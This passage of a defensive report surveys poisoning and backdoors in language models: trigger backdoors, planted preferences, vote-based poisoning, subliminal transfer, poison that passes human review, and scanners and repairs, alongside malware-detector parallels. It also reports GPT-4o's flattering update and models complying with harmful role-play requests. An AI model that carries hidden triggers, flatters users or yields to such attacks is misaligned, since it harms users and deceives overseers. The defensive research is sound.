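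Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. After fine-tuning on clean data, their attack with a natural trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in a model of 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The trigger had little effect before fine-tuning because the models had not learned the format in which agents receive requests. Once they had learned it, they ran the attacker's command.

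Fine-tuning removed much of Graf and colleagues' planted preference but little of Hu and colleagues' backdoor, possibly because the two types of poison act differently. A planted preference affects ordinary answers, so ordinary training examples can correct it. A backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears, and clean examples do not contain the trigger.

That explanation does not cover every result. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. A later round of clean preference training removed it, even though the clean data did not contain the trigger. That training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour the backdoor had disabled. The clean examples in the experiment with German questions also targeted what the backdoor changed. Clean training may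 therefore work best when it happens to cover the attacker's chosen behaviour.

However, in an earlier experiment that Souly and colleagues discuss, backdoors planted by fine-tuning a version of Anthropic's Claude survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Developers cannot rely on fine-tuning to undo poisoning from pretraining, although not every poisoned document in the pretraining data will necessarily affect the finished model.

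### Stating poison as a count or a share

Malware studies usually report poison as a share of the training set, such as the 1% in Severi and colleagues' attack. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also report a share, as do Graf and colleagues. Most experiments cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned samples matters, because each determines the other when the training set's size is fixed.

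Graf and colleagues' results allow a comparison because they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoned share a larger model was trained on more poison. The next table converts the poisoned shares to approximate token counts and gives the effect before fine-tuning.

| Model size (parameters) | Share poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference for the attacker's company |
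|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 points |

Models that saw about the same number of poisoned tokens changed by about the same amount, even when the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. The effect levels off near 20 points. Larger models may also learn more from each example, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens. Still, the result agrees with Souly and colleagues and extends the pattern to an attack without a trigger.

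Measuring poison as a share of the corpus can also make an unchanged risk look smaller. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a corpus, because 6.5% of Wikipedia could be altered and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of an earlier Olmo dataset, which gives about 0.27%. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, which would reduce that figure to about 0.004%. The two Wikipedia shares were measured differently, so the drop does not show how much the corpus grew. But adding other text to a corpus lowers Wikipedia's share without reducing the number of articles an attacker could alter.

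The same applies to the Pravda network's 40,000 pages in Common Crawl, which were 0.002% of a typical release. If they survived at Olmo 3's average rate of about one page in eighty, around 500 would reach the training mix, twice the number in Souly and colleagues' experiments. These pages contain no trigger, so the comparison does not mean that they would plant anything, but their small share alone is no reason to dismiss them.

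It is uncertain whether the number of poisoned files, rather than their share of the corpus, matters as much for malware detectors. If the share matters, an attacker would need a million files to poison 1% of a vendor's 100 million, but if the number matters, the 6,000 that Severi and colleagues used might still be enough. The number may well matter for a pattern with rare values, which resembles a trigger phrase. It is less likely to matter for a combination of values common in ordinary software, because the number of clean files with that combination grows with the corpus. Vendors could test this with little effort by adding clean files to a training set while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. Until they do, they can't safely assume that an attacker would need a million files.

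A defender of pretraining data should therefore plan around the number of poisoned documents and tokens, rather than their percentage of the corpus. Percentages are still useful for describing how much good data a filter removes and for assessing attacks that aim to make a model worse overall.

Planning around the number of poisoned documents also changes how much a filter has to remove. Suppose an attacker gets 100,000 comments onto web pages. At the HalfLife survival rates, about 4,000 would reach the corpus. A new filter that removed 90% of those would leave 400, still more than the 250 that planted a backdoor. To get down to 100, the number that failed to plant one in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the filter would have to remove 97.5%, or 99.75% if the attacker posted ten times as many comments.

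## Protecting fine-tuning data

The number of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning too, so a developer cannot rely on clean examples to dilute them. But fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to read. At two minutes an example, one person working full-time could read 50,000 in about ten months. Developers also usually know who supplied the examples, and many examples carry a rating or a preferred answer that a supplier can get wrong or falsify. A developer buying fine-tuning data is therefore in much the same position as an antivirus company receiving samples, and that company's controls should work better here than on web text. They work against careless suppliers and floods of false votes, but much less well against poison that looks like an ordinary, correct answer.

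### Who can reach the data

| Route | What the outsider controls | Nearest case among antivirus companies |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted annotators | Answers and rankings, sometimes the questions | Samples and verdicts from partner companies |
| Public instruction sets | Questions and answers | Files that anyone can upload to VirusTotal |
| Users' conversations and ratings | The user's messages and votes, but not the model's answers | Reports from customers' machines |
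| Customers' uploads to fine-tuning services | The whole training set, for that customer's copy of the model | None close |
| Text written by other models | The answers, for whoever controls the writing model or its instructions | Verdicts copied from another vendor |

Outside firms often manage the annotators, and their checks can fail for a long time. Internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. describe a project in which contractors for the data company Scale AI helped to train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism, contributors flooded the project with gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, and in many cases were still paid. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider separately found the company's training materials for three clients in publicly accessible online documents,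 some of which outsiders could edit. There is no evidence that anyone changed the instructions in those documents, but doing so could have misled every annotator who followed them, and the records would still have listed honest suppliers.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of attacks on image generators, describes two common checks that annotation platforms run on their workers: questions with known answers and a trust score for each worker. These should catch people who submit gibberish, but they would not catch an annotator who answers honestly on every subject except one. The study used poisoned image pairs built to pass these checks. It assumes, without testing, that an attacker can get work as an annotator.

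Poison in customers' uploads is easier to contain because it affects only the customer's own copy of the model. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where the customer chooses every example. Such poison could reach other people if the provider reused uploads to train its general models, which a provider can avoid by keeping uploads out of that training data. Customers can also poison their own copy by accident if they upload a public dataset that somebody else has tampered with.

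### Ratings from users

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and some train on them. These ratings are much like the customer reports that Microsoft learned to doubt in 2013. Spam filters, which also learn from users' reports, have the longest record of attempts to abuse such feedback.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Spammers later tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam" (Bursztein, 2018, *Attacks against machine learning*). Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein does not say whether any of them changed what the filter let through. Kaspersky's researchers, writing on Securelist, consider poisoning far more dangerous to their own spam filter than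 specially crafted messages, because outsiders cannot interact with that model directly.

Bursztein recommends three controls. A company should limit how many examples each user can contribute, or give less weight to each further report from the same user. It should run the new filter beside the old one on the same messages and compare the results. It should not launch a filter that makes mistakes on a fixed, carefully chosen test set.

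In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant a false belief in a chatbot just by asking questions and voting on the answers. The model wrote every answer, so the attacker had to ask questions that sometimes led it to give the false answer, then vote for that answer. The team simulated this by fine-tuning an open 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of which came from the attacker.

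| What the votes promoted | How often the model chose it over a correct alternative | How often it appeared in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| An animal that does not exist | 51% or 65%, depending on the questions used, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Program code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The danger looks very different on the two measures. The model often chose the false statement when asked to pick between two, but when it had to answer in its own words, its answers followed what it had learned in pretraining. This held when the team increased the dataset to 5,000 examples and the attacker's share to 40%. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of free answers about the invented animal or the news contained the falsehood. Insecure code was much easier to plant, probably because the model could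 already write it and the poisoning only had to make it do so more often.

Adding more ordinary votes gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The attack was weaker when Hillel and colleagues replaced their main training method, which learns from single votes, with one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They reported an effect of 11% on the two-way choices and 5% on free answers. They call this comparable, but 11% is far below 51%. They could not test the safeguards that commercial companies may apply before training on votes.

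Honest user feedback can damage a model without any attacker. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, a small trial had suggested that users liked the new model, and the company trusted that result over testers who felt that something was slightly off. The trial measured approval, partly through the same kind of votes, so it was probably biased toward flattery too.

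Users also sincerely reward bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers he got by bypassing its safety training. Treating that praise as a sign of quality would train the model to give such answers again. Votes are better used to find conversations worth examining, with the quality of the answers judged separately.

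### Poison that reviewers cannot see

Public instruction sets are collections of questions with model answers that anyone can download and train on. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned Alpaca, one of the best known, which has 52,000 examples. They had another model write short answers to Alpaca's questions under instructions to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable warmth towards it. The remaining answers looked like brief, helpful replies, such as one that converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit and another that puts a sentence into the passive voice.

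Models fine-tuned on these answers nevertheless developed the preference. For the results below, Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers, and each student model trained on 20,000 of them. The team asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing in a given category and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers never did.

| Model trained on the answers | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
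|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 96% | 12% |

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. They gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to remove suspicious answers, and they had another model reword every answer. They also trained a classifier on examples of the poison, but it identified the source of an answer only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possibilities. A human reviewer is unlikely to do better, since the individual answers, like Severi and colleagues' harmless programs, contain nothing wrong.

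The attack is limited because its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned. That is realistic if a developer adopts a tampered public dataset whole or has one compromised model write all the answers, but much less so if the attacker is one annotator among a hundred. Since some attacks depend on the share of poisoned examples and others on the number, a developer should limit both the share and the number of examples that come from each supplier.

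Poisoning preference data, in which a rater marks the better of two answers, requires changing less of it. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the pairs planted a backdoor and flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker who can only add new pairs may need a great many. The paper itself studies an attacker who flips existing labels, as a dishonest rater could.

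Careless rating has similar effects. Developers often use human preferences to train a reward model, which then scores a chatbot's answers during further training. *CleanRM* (2026) found that reward models memorise errors in the ratings and pass them on. In its case study, chatbots trained with such reward models, including some built with four existing methods for handling errors, agreed to write messages persuading a teenager to try drugs when the request was framed as role-play. *CleanRM* proposes using a small set of carefully checked ratings to correct the large, unreliable one. Bursztein's fixed test set serves a similar purpose, and both require someone to decide which examples to trust fully.

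### Text written by other models

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it fine-tunes on ideal answers written by humans or existing models. A developer who fine-tunes on a model's answers inherits that model's errors, much as an antivirus company inherited a rival's mistake by copying its verdict.

A harmless example shows how errors can spread into fine-tuning data. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained about the model's manner. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. According to its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the cause was a reward meant to encourage a selectable "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7%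 of its uses of "goblin", but the habit also spread to answers given without it. Model-written answers mentioning these creatures then entered the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause.

The company removed the reward and filtered out examples that contained the words. It could filter them because the fault was a few words it could search for. The preferences in Draganov and colleagues' data left no such words.

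Their experiment built on earlier work on subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiments. Researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often said cats. The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals with a smaller open model.

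In the original experiments, the trait passed only when teacher and student started from the same base model, which would limit the danger. According to Draganov and colleagues, the effect fell almost to zero when GPT-4o generated the numbers and a Qwen model trained on them. The usual explanation is that copying the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and that this transfers the trait only if both models started with the same parameters.

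Later work found some transfer even when this condition is not met. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small open models. They counted a run as a success if the student became more likely to name the animal than any student trained on a neutral model's numbers. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the typical success raised the animal's probability by 35 percentage points. When they came from different model families, 14% succeeded, and the typical success raised it by 2.5 points. Draganov and colleagues found much stronger transfer between families, but they used written answers, which can convey more than numbers.

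Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. In one test, a model named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training with a medium-sized add-on, and only 10.3% with a very large one. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model or changed the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained a whole model, though a very small one with 160 million parameters. Developers cannot treat ordinary fine-tuning as protection, but the number experiments don't show that hidden traits pass easily between any two commercial models.

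The safest assumption is that text from a related model deserves the most suspicion, which is a practical problem because a company's own previous model is the most convenient source of generated text. The supplier record for such text should name the model and version, its instructions, and the base model it was trained from. If the model later proves faulty, the developer can at least find everything it wrote.

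Developers also use models to grade answers, which can hide faults. If the grader comes from the same family as the model that wrote the answer, its approval adds little, as when two antivirus products run the same engine. Even unrelated graders can miss the same things, as the six models that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested did. A developer who uses several graders can have people check a sample to measure how often two graders make the same mistake, and should count graders that usually err together as one vote.

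### An intake check for 50,000 examples

When a developer combines fine-tuning examples from several sources, the record for each example should include its author, the person or model that rated it, the firm that employed them, the date and a cryptographic hash. The developer can use these records to check the examples and apply limits before training.

| Source | Examples | Suppliers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
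| Contracted annotators | 20,000 | 100 people | 200 examples each |
| Rated conversations | 10,000 | At least 2,000 accounts | 5 examples each |
| A public instruction set | 10,000 | 1 | 20% of the whole |
| Answers from an earlier model | 10,000 | 1 | 20% of the whole |

An attacker would need 20 accounts to get 100 votes into the set, the number that shifted Hillel and colleagues' model. This is a small obstacle, since Bursztein found that such limits had created a busy black market in accounts. The developer should therefore also look for groups of accounts that vote on the same odd subject, such as a nonexistent animal.

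The limit on examples per annotator is a compromise. One person supplying 200 examples could plant a backdoor alone, since 90 were enough in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A limit of 25 would prevent that, but the developer would have to hire 800 annotators, more of whom would be strangers.

Next, people who did not supply the data read a random sample of n examples. If 250 of the 50,000 examples are bad and the reviewers recognise every bad example they read, their chance of missing the problem is about (1 − n/50,000)^250. The last column assumes that they spot only 14.7% of the bad examples they read, the rate for fluent poison in *SilentRetrieval*.

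| Examples read | Time at two minutes each | Chance of missing all 250, perfect reviewers | Chance of missing all 250, reviewers who spot 14.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 hours | 61% | 93% |
| 300 | 10 hours | 22% | 80% |
| 500 | 17 hours | 8% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 0.6% | 48% |
| 4,000 | 133 hours | Almost zero | 5% |

Reviewing a sample of 1,000 examples would be enough if the poison were obvious. A flag from one of the weaker reviewers is weak evidence of poisoning. At the 7.3% false-alarm rate in *SilentRetrieval*, the sample would produce about 73 false flags and, on average, less than one correct one.

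The developer can improve the chance of finding bad examples, without reading more of them, by sampling each annotator separately. Suppose one of the 100 annotators has made half of his 200 examples bad. Reading 500 examples drawn at random from the whole set would miss all of his bad ones 37% of the time. Reading five from each annotator, which is the same number in total, would miss them only 3% of the time. These figures assume that reviewers recognise a bad example when they read it, so sampling by annotator would not help with poison like Draganov and colleagues', which can't be found by reading more answers.

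To detect poison of that sort, the developer has to test how the data changes a model. They fine-tune once on all the data and once without each source, then put the same questions to every resulting model. If the models name Ronald Reagan as their favourite president only when the public instruction set is included, the developer has found the source without finding a single bad example. With four sources, this takes five runs, including the one on all the data. Treating the annotators as ten groups of ten adds ten more, and the developer can split a suspicious group further. Small differences between runs arise by chance, so it would be prudent to do each run three times, which makes 45 runs. That is reasonable for a small model and expensive for a large one, though the developer could run the comparison on a smaller model first.

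Leaving out one source at a time can miss poison that is spread over several. If two sources each hold 125 bad examples, removing either leaves 125, which may still be enough to poison the model. OpenAI had a similar problem with a GPT-4o update, in which each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. A better method is to start with a core of well-checked examples, add each source to it separately to isolate that source's effect, and then test the full combination. Neither method is likely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger the developer does not know.

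## Testing before release and withdrawing poisoned data afterwards

Checks on the data will miss some poison, so a developer also has to examine the trained model. Antivirus companies routinely run each new signature or classifier over files they know to be harmless, hold it back if it flags any of them, and watch for false alarms on customers' machines after release. Batchelder and Jia list these measures as Microsoft's established protection against false alarms.

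### Testing against files known to be clean

The test needs a large and trustworthy collection of harmless files, and software makers are best placed to supply one. VirusTotal (2015) announced a project, "trusted source", in which very large software companies share details of the files in their catalogues. If an engine flags a genuine Windows file, VirusTotal alerts the engine's maker and leaves the detection out of the file's total. It also tags the file when passing it to other vendors, so that they can ignore the false verdict. In Kaspersky's demonstration five years earlier, vendors had copied false verdicts.

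Microsoft was the only participant in the first week of VirusTotal's false-positive project, after which VirusTotal reported over 6,000 false positives "fixed". Grooten (2015), in *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives*, wrote only that the project had detected that many. His wording is safer because VirusTotal can notify a vendor but cannot correct the vendor's engine. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* still sends people with a wrongly flagged file to the vendor responsible.

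Grooten contrasts the project with an industry exchange of information about clean files, which aims to prevent false alarms. Both approaches protect only software that somebody has listed. Microsoft's software still flagged a Brother printer installer in 2013, perhaps because the installer was not among its clean files.

### How quickly vendors withdraw a mistake

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an update that wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as malware. Some Windows XP computers crashed or began shutting down. eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* reported that the update had passed McAfee's quality testing and that the company was still investigating how the error got through.

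Krebs on Security (2010) published a McAfee statement at 10:56 a.m. Pacific time saying the company had already removed the update from its download servers for corporate customers, so the withdrawal took less than five hours. In Channel Futures' *McAfee Apologizes for Killing Windows*, McAfee estimated that the error had affected less than 0.5% of its enterprise accounts. Withdrawing the update did not repair the affected computers, and US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government notice, advised users to install a separate correction and the next update.

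A vendor that has kept the previous version of a machine learning model can withdraw the new one in much the same way. On 25 April 2025, customers of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, noticed that it was treating Gmail messages as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reports that Microsoft had gone back to the previous working model by 1 May. Days earlier, another model error had affected Adobe emails for about 50 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*.

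Undoing the consequences can take longer. In February 2026, Microsoft's anti-phishing system blocked legitimate business emails. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that after about a week Microsoft had delivered only some of them, partly because the process for releasing them was also faulty.

### Why the test works less well for language models

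Every file on a clean list has one correct verdict, so a program can check millions of them automatically. Most questions put to a language model have many acceptable answers, and nobody can list every question users will ask. A developer can still keep a fixed set of questions with known answers and compare each new model's score with the previous model's.

Such comparisons sometimes reveal tampering. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and compared them with clean models fine-tuned in the same way. Scores on three standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' scores. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10%. TruthfulQA scores fell when the backdoor stopped the model refusing harmful requests and rose when it made the model's tone negative. A developer needs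 a clean model for comparison to notice such a change, and ordinary fine-tuning could also cause one.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that sleeper agents, models that behave harmfully when given a cue such as the current year, pass standard safety evaluations. Testing a malware detector on harmless files has a similar weakness, because it checks for false alarms and would not reveal the malware that Severi and colleagues' backdoor lets through.

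Monitoring after release also works less well for foundation models. Antivirus customers will complain if a false detection stops their printer from working, but someone who types a secret phrase to make a chatbot answer a harmful request has no reason to report it.

### Searching a trained model for a backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners can find malicious code hidden in a model's files but not a backdoor, which is behaviour stored in the model's parameters. Researchers have therefore tried to find the backdoor's trigger by examining how the model behaves.

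*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs, which often include training examples. It then picks out recurring fragments and adds each one to ordinary questions. A fragment is suspicious if it makes the answer unusually predictable and very different from the normal one, and if the model processes it almost separately from the question. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten most suspicious fragments changes the model's behaviour.

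The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed phrase and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team mainly considered fixed triggers and warns that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

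Without that extra training, an approximate trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor using phrases for Joe Biden, and it also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A defender therefore has more inputs that could reveal the backdoor, but blocking only the exact trigger in users' messages would not make the model safe.

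Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search, in which the defender knows what bad behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean model. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. This was an easy version of the problem because the team had included the trigger among the candidates. Even so, each test required the model to generate about 3.6 million answers. Allowing any pair of those tokens as the trigger would raise the number of candidates to 576 million.

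A high rank was not proof of a backdoor either. In one model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also produced the false "safe" label. More elaborate searches, which adjust a string step by step, never recovered the trigger. They found strings that bypass a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a test that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The researchers train a public model that they believe to be clean to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models 518 groups of prompts and rank the groups by how much the models differ. Groups related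 to the trigger tend to rank high, which can show the defender what subject to investigate.

The method scored 0.88 and 0.91 on two models with backdoors that bypass safety training, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scored 0.31. On a sleeper agent triggered by a code word, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The team had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, so a defender with an unrelated set of prompts might get worse results. The public model could also have trained on the same poisoned web pages as the suspect model, and then the two might not differ.

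Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. Statistical checks of a model's parameters became less effective as models grew, while methods that reconstruct the trigger held up better but needed more computing. Clean models also had accidental weaknesses that resembled backdoors and caused false alarms. The programme largely did not examine models above seven billion parameters.

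Bullwinkel et al., Hughes et al. and Haselhorst et al. all tested backdoors planted after pretraining, often with a large share of poisoned data. Most of Hughes et al.'s models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned. These three studies do not show whether the same methods would find a backdoor planted by 250 documents among billions. So few documents may leave the model with a weaker memory of the poisoned text.

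### What it costs to repair a model

An antivirus vendor that finds a bad signature can delete it, and can usually retrain a small classifier without the poisoned files. A language model's developer can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. That works if the fault came from recent fine-tuning, but if the poison was in the pretraining data, earlier versions built on the same base model were trained on it too.

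The most thorough repair is to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, and repeat the rest of the training without the poisoned data. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this as the standard for judging repairs that need less computation in models of physical equipment, because it produces a model equivalent to one never trained on the poison. The computation needed depends on how much training comes after the checkpoint.

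Resuming pretraining from a checkpoint that predates the poison may save little. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the first should appear about 0.4% of the way through, so a developer who wants to remove the effect of all of them has to repeat almost the whole run. A checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of the documents, the number that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Resuming there would save two fifths of the training cost, but it would be risky because the number needed depends on the behaviour being planted. Recovering from poisoned fine-tuning data costs far less, since the developer can start again from the finished base model.

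Unlearning, which takes less computation, trains the model to do worse on examples that the developer has identified as poison. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) estimates that this takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor for about 1,000 poisoned examples in a model that summarises text. Its method checks summary quality during training and restores an earlier checkpoint if quality falls too far. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a small image classifier trained on thousands of mislabelled pictures. Several restored the classifier's accuracy, but two kept it useful while leaving the poison's effect almost intact. Good performance on ordinary inputs is therefore not evidence that unlearning has worked.

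Further training does not require the developer to identify the poison, but it leaves some backdoors in place and can make them harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well on prompts chosen to make it misbehave, had this effect.

Developers can also try removing parts of the model. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads, components that relate words to one another. This reduced the success rate of attacks that stopped the model refusing harmful requests from 21% to 10%, but the model lost about a quarter of its score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative were no easier to remove than its general ability, and some became stronger after the team deleted 90% of the parameters. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested a more precise method on models of one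 and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Suppressing certain internal features stopped the switch, but features that recognised the trigger did not always control the behaviour. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that compares each answer with the model's normal behaviour and regularly asks questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but it tested only one published backdoored model. Filtering avoids retraining, but it adds computation to every answer and would probably miss a slight bias or a subtle flaw in program code.

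### Records that make repair possible

A developer who learns that a website was hostile has to find out whether and when its pages entered a training run. The signed, append-only record that the 2025 government guidance recommends would help if it covered the data's use in training as well as its origin.

| Record | What it lets the developer do |
|---|---|
| Each document's hash, address and copying date | Find everything that came from a hostile source |
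| The version of the filters that admitted it | Look for other documents that got through in the same way |
| The run and the point in it at which the model saw the document | Choose a checkpoint and estimate the cost of repeating the rest |
| Checkpoints, with their hashes | Resume training from a copy that nobody has altered |
| Models built from this one or trained on its answers | Find others that may have inherited the fault |

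Storing a 32-byte hash and an eight-byte position for each of Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents would take about 126 gigabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

Some open developers publish much of this. Olmo 3's developers describe their filters and sources and give the date of their Wikipedia dump, which is enough to rule out later vandalism. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, released checkpoints from throughout pretraining and tools for reconstructing the order of the training data. With these, a developer can find the point in training where a document appeared and resume from an earlier checkpoint.

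Commercial developers can do some of the same work internally. OpenAI evidently can search its fine-tuning data, since it traced the goblin habit into the data for GPT-5.5. To find poisoned data that reads normally, a developer would have to search by supplier or source, which is possible only if it keeps those details attached to the data through every step of filtering and rewriting.

Withdrawal is harder once a developer has released a model for others to download. McAfee could send its customers a corrected update, but the publisher of an open model cannot replace the copies on other people's machines or the models they have built from them. The publisher can issue a warning with the hash of the affected version, so that anyone who recorded which version they used can check whether theirs is affected.
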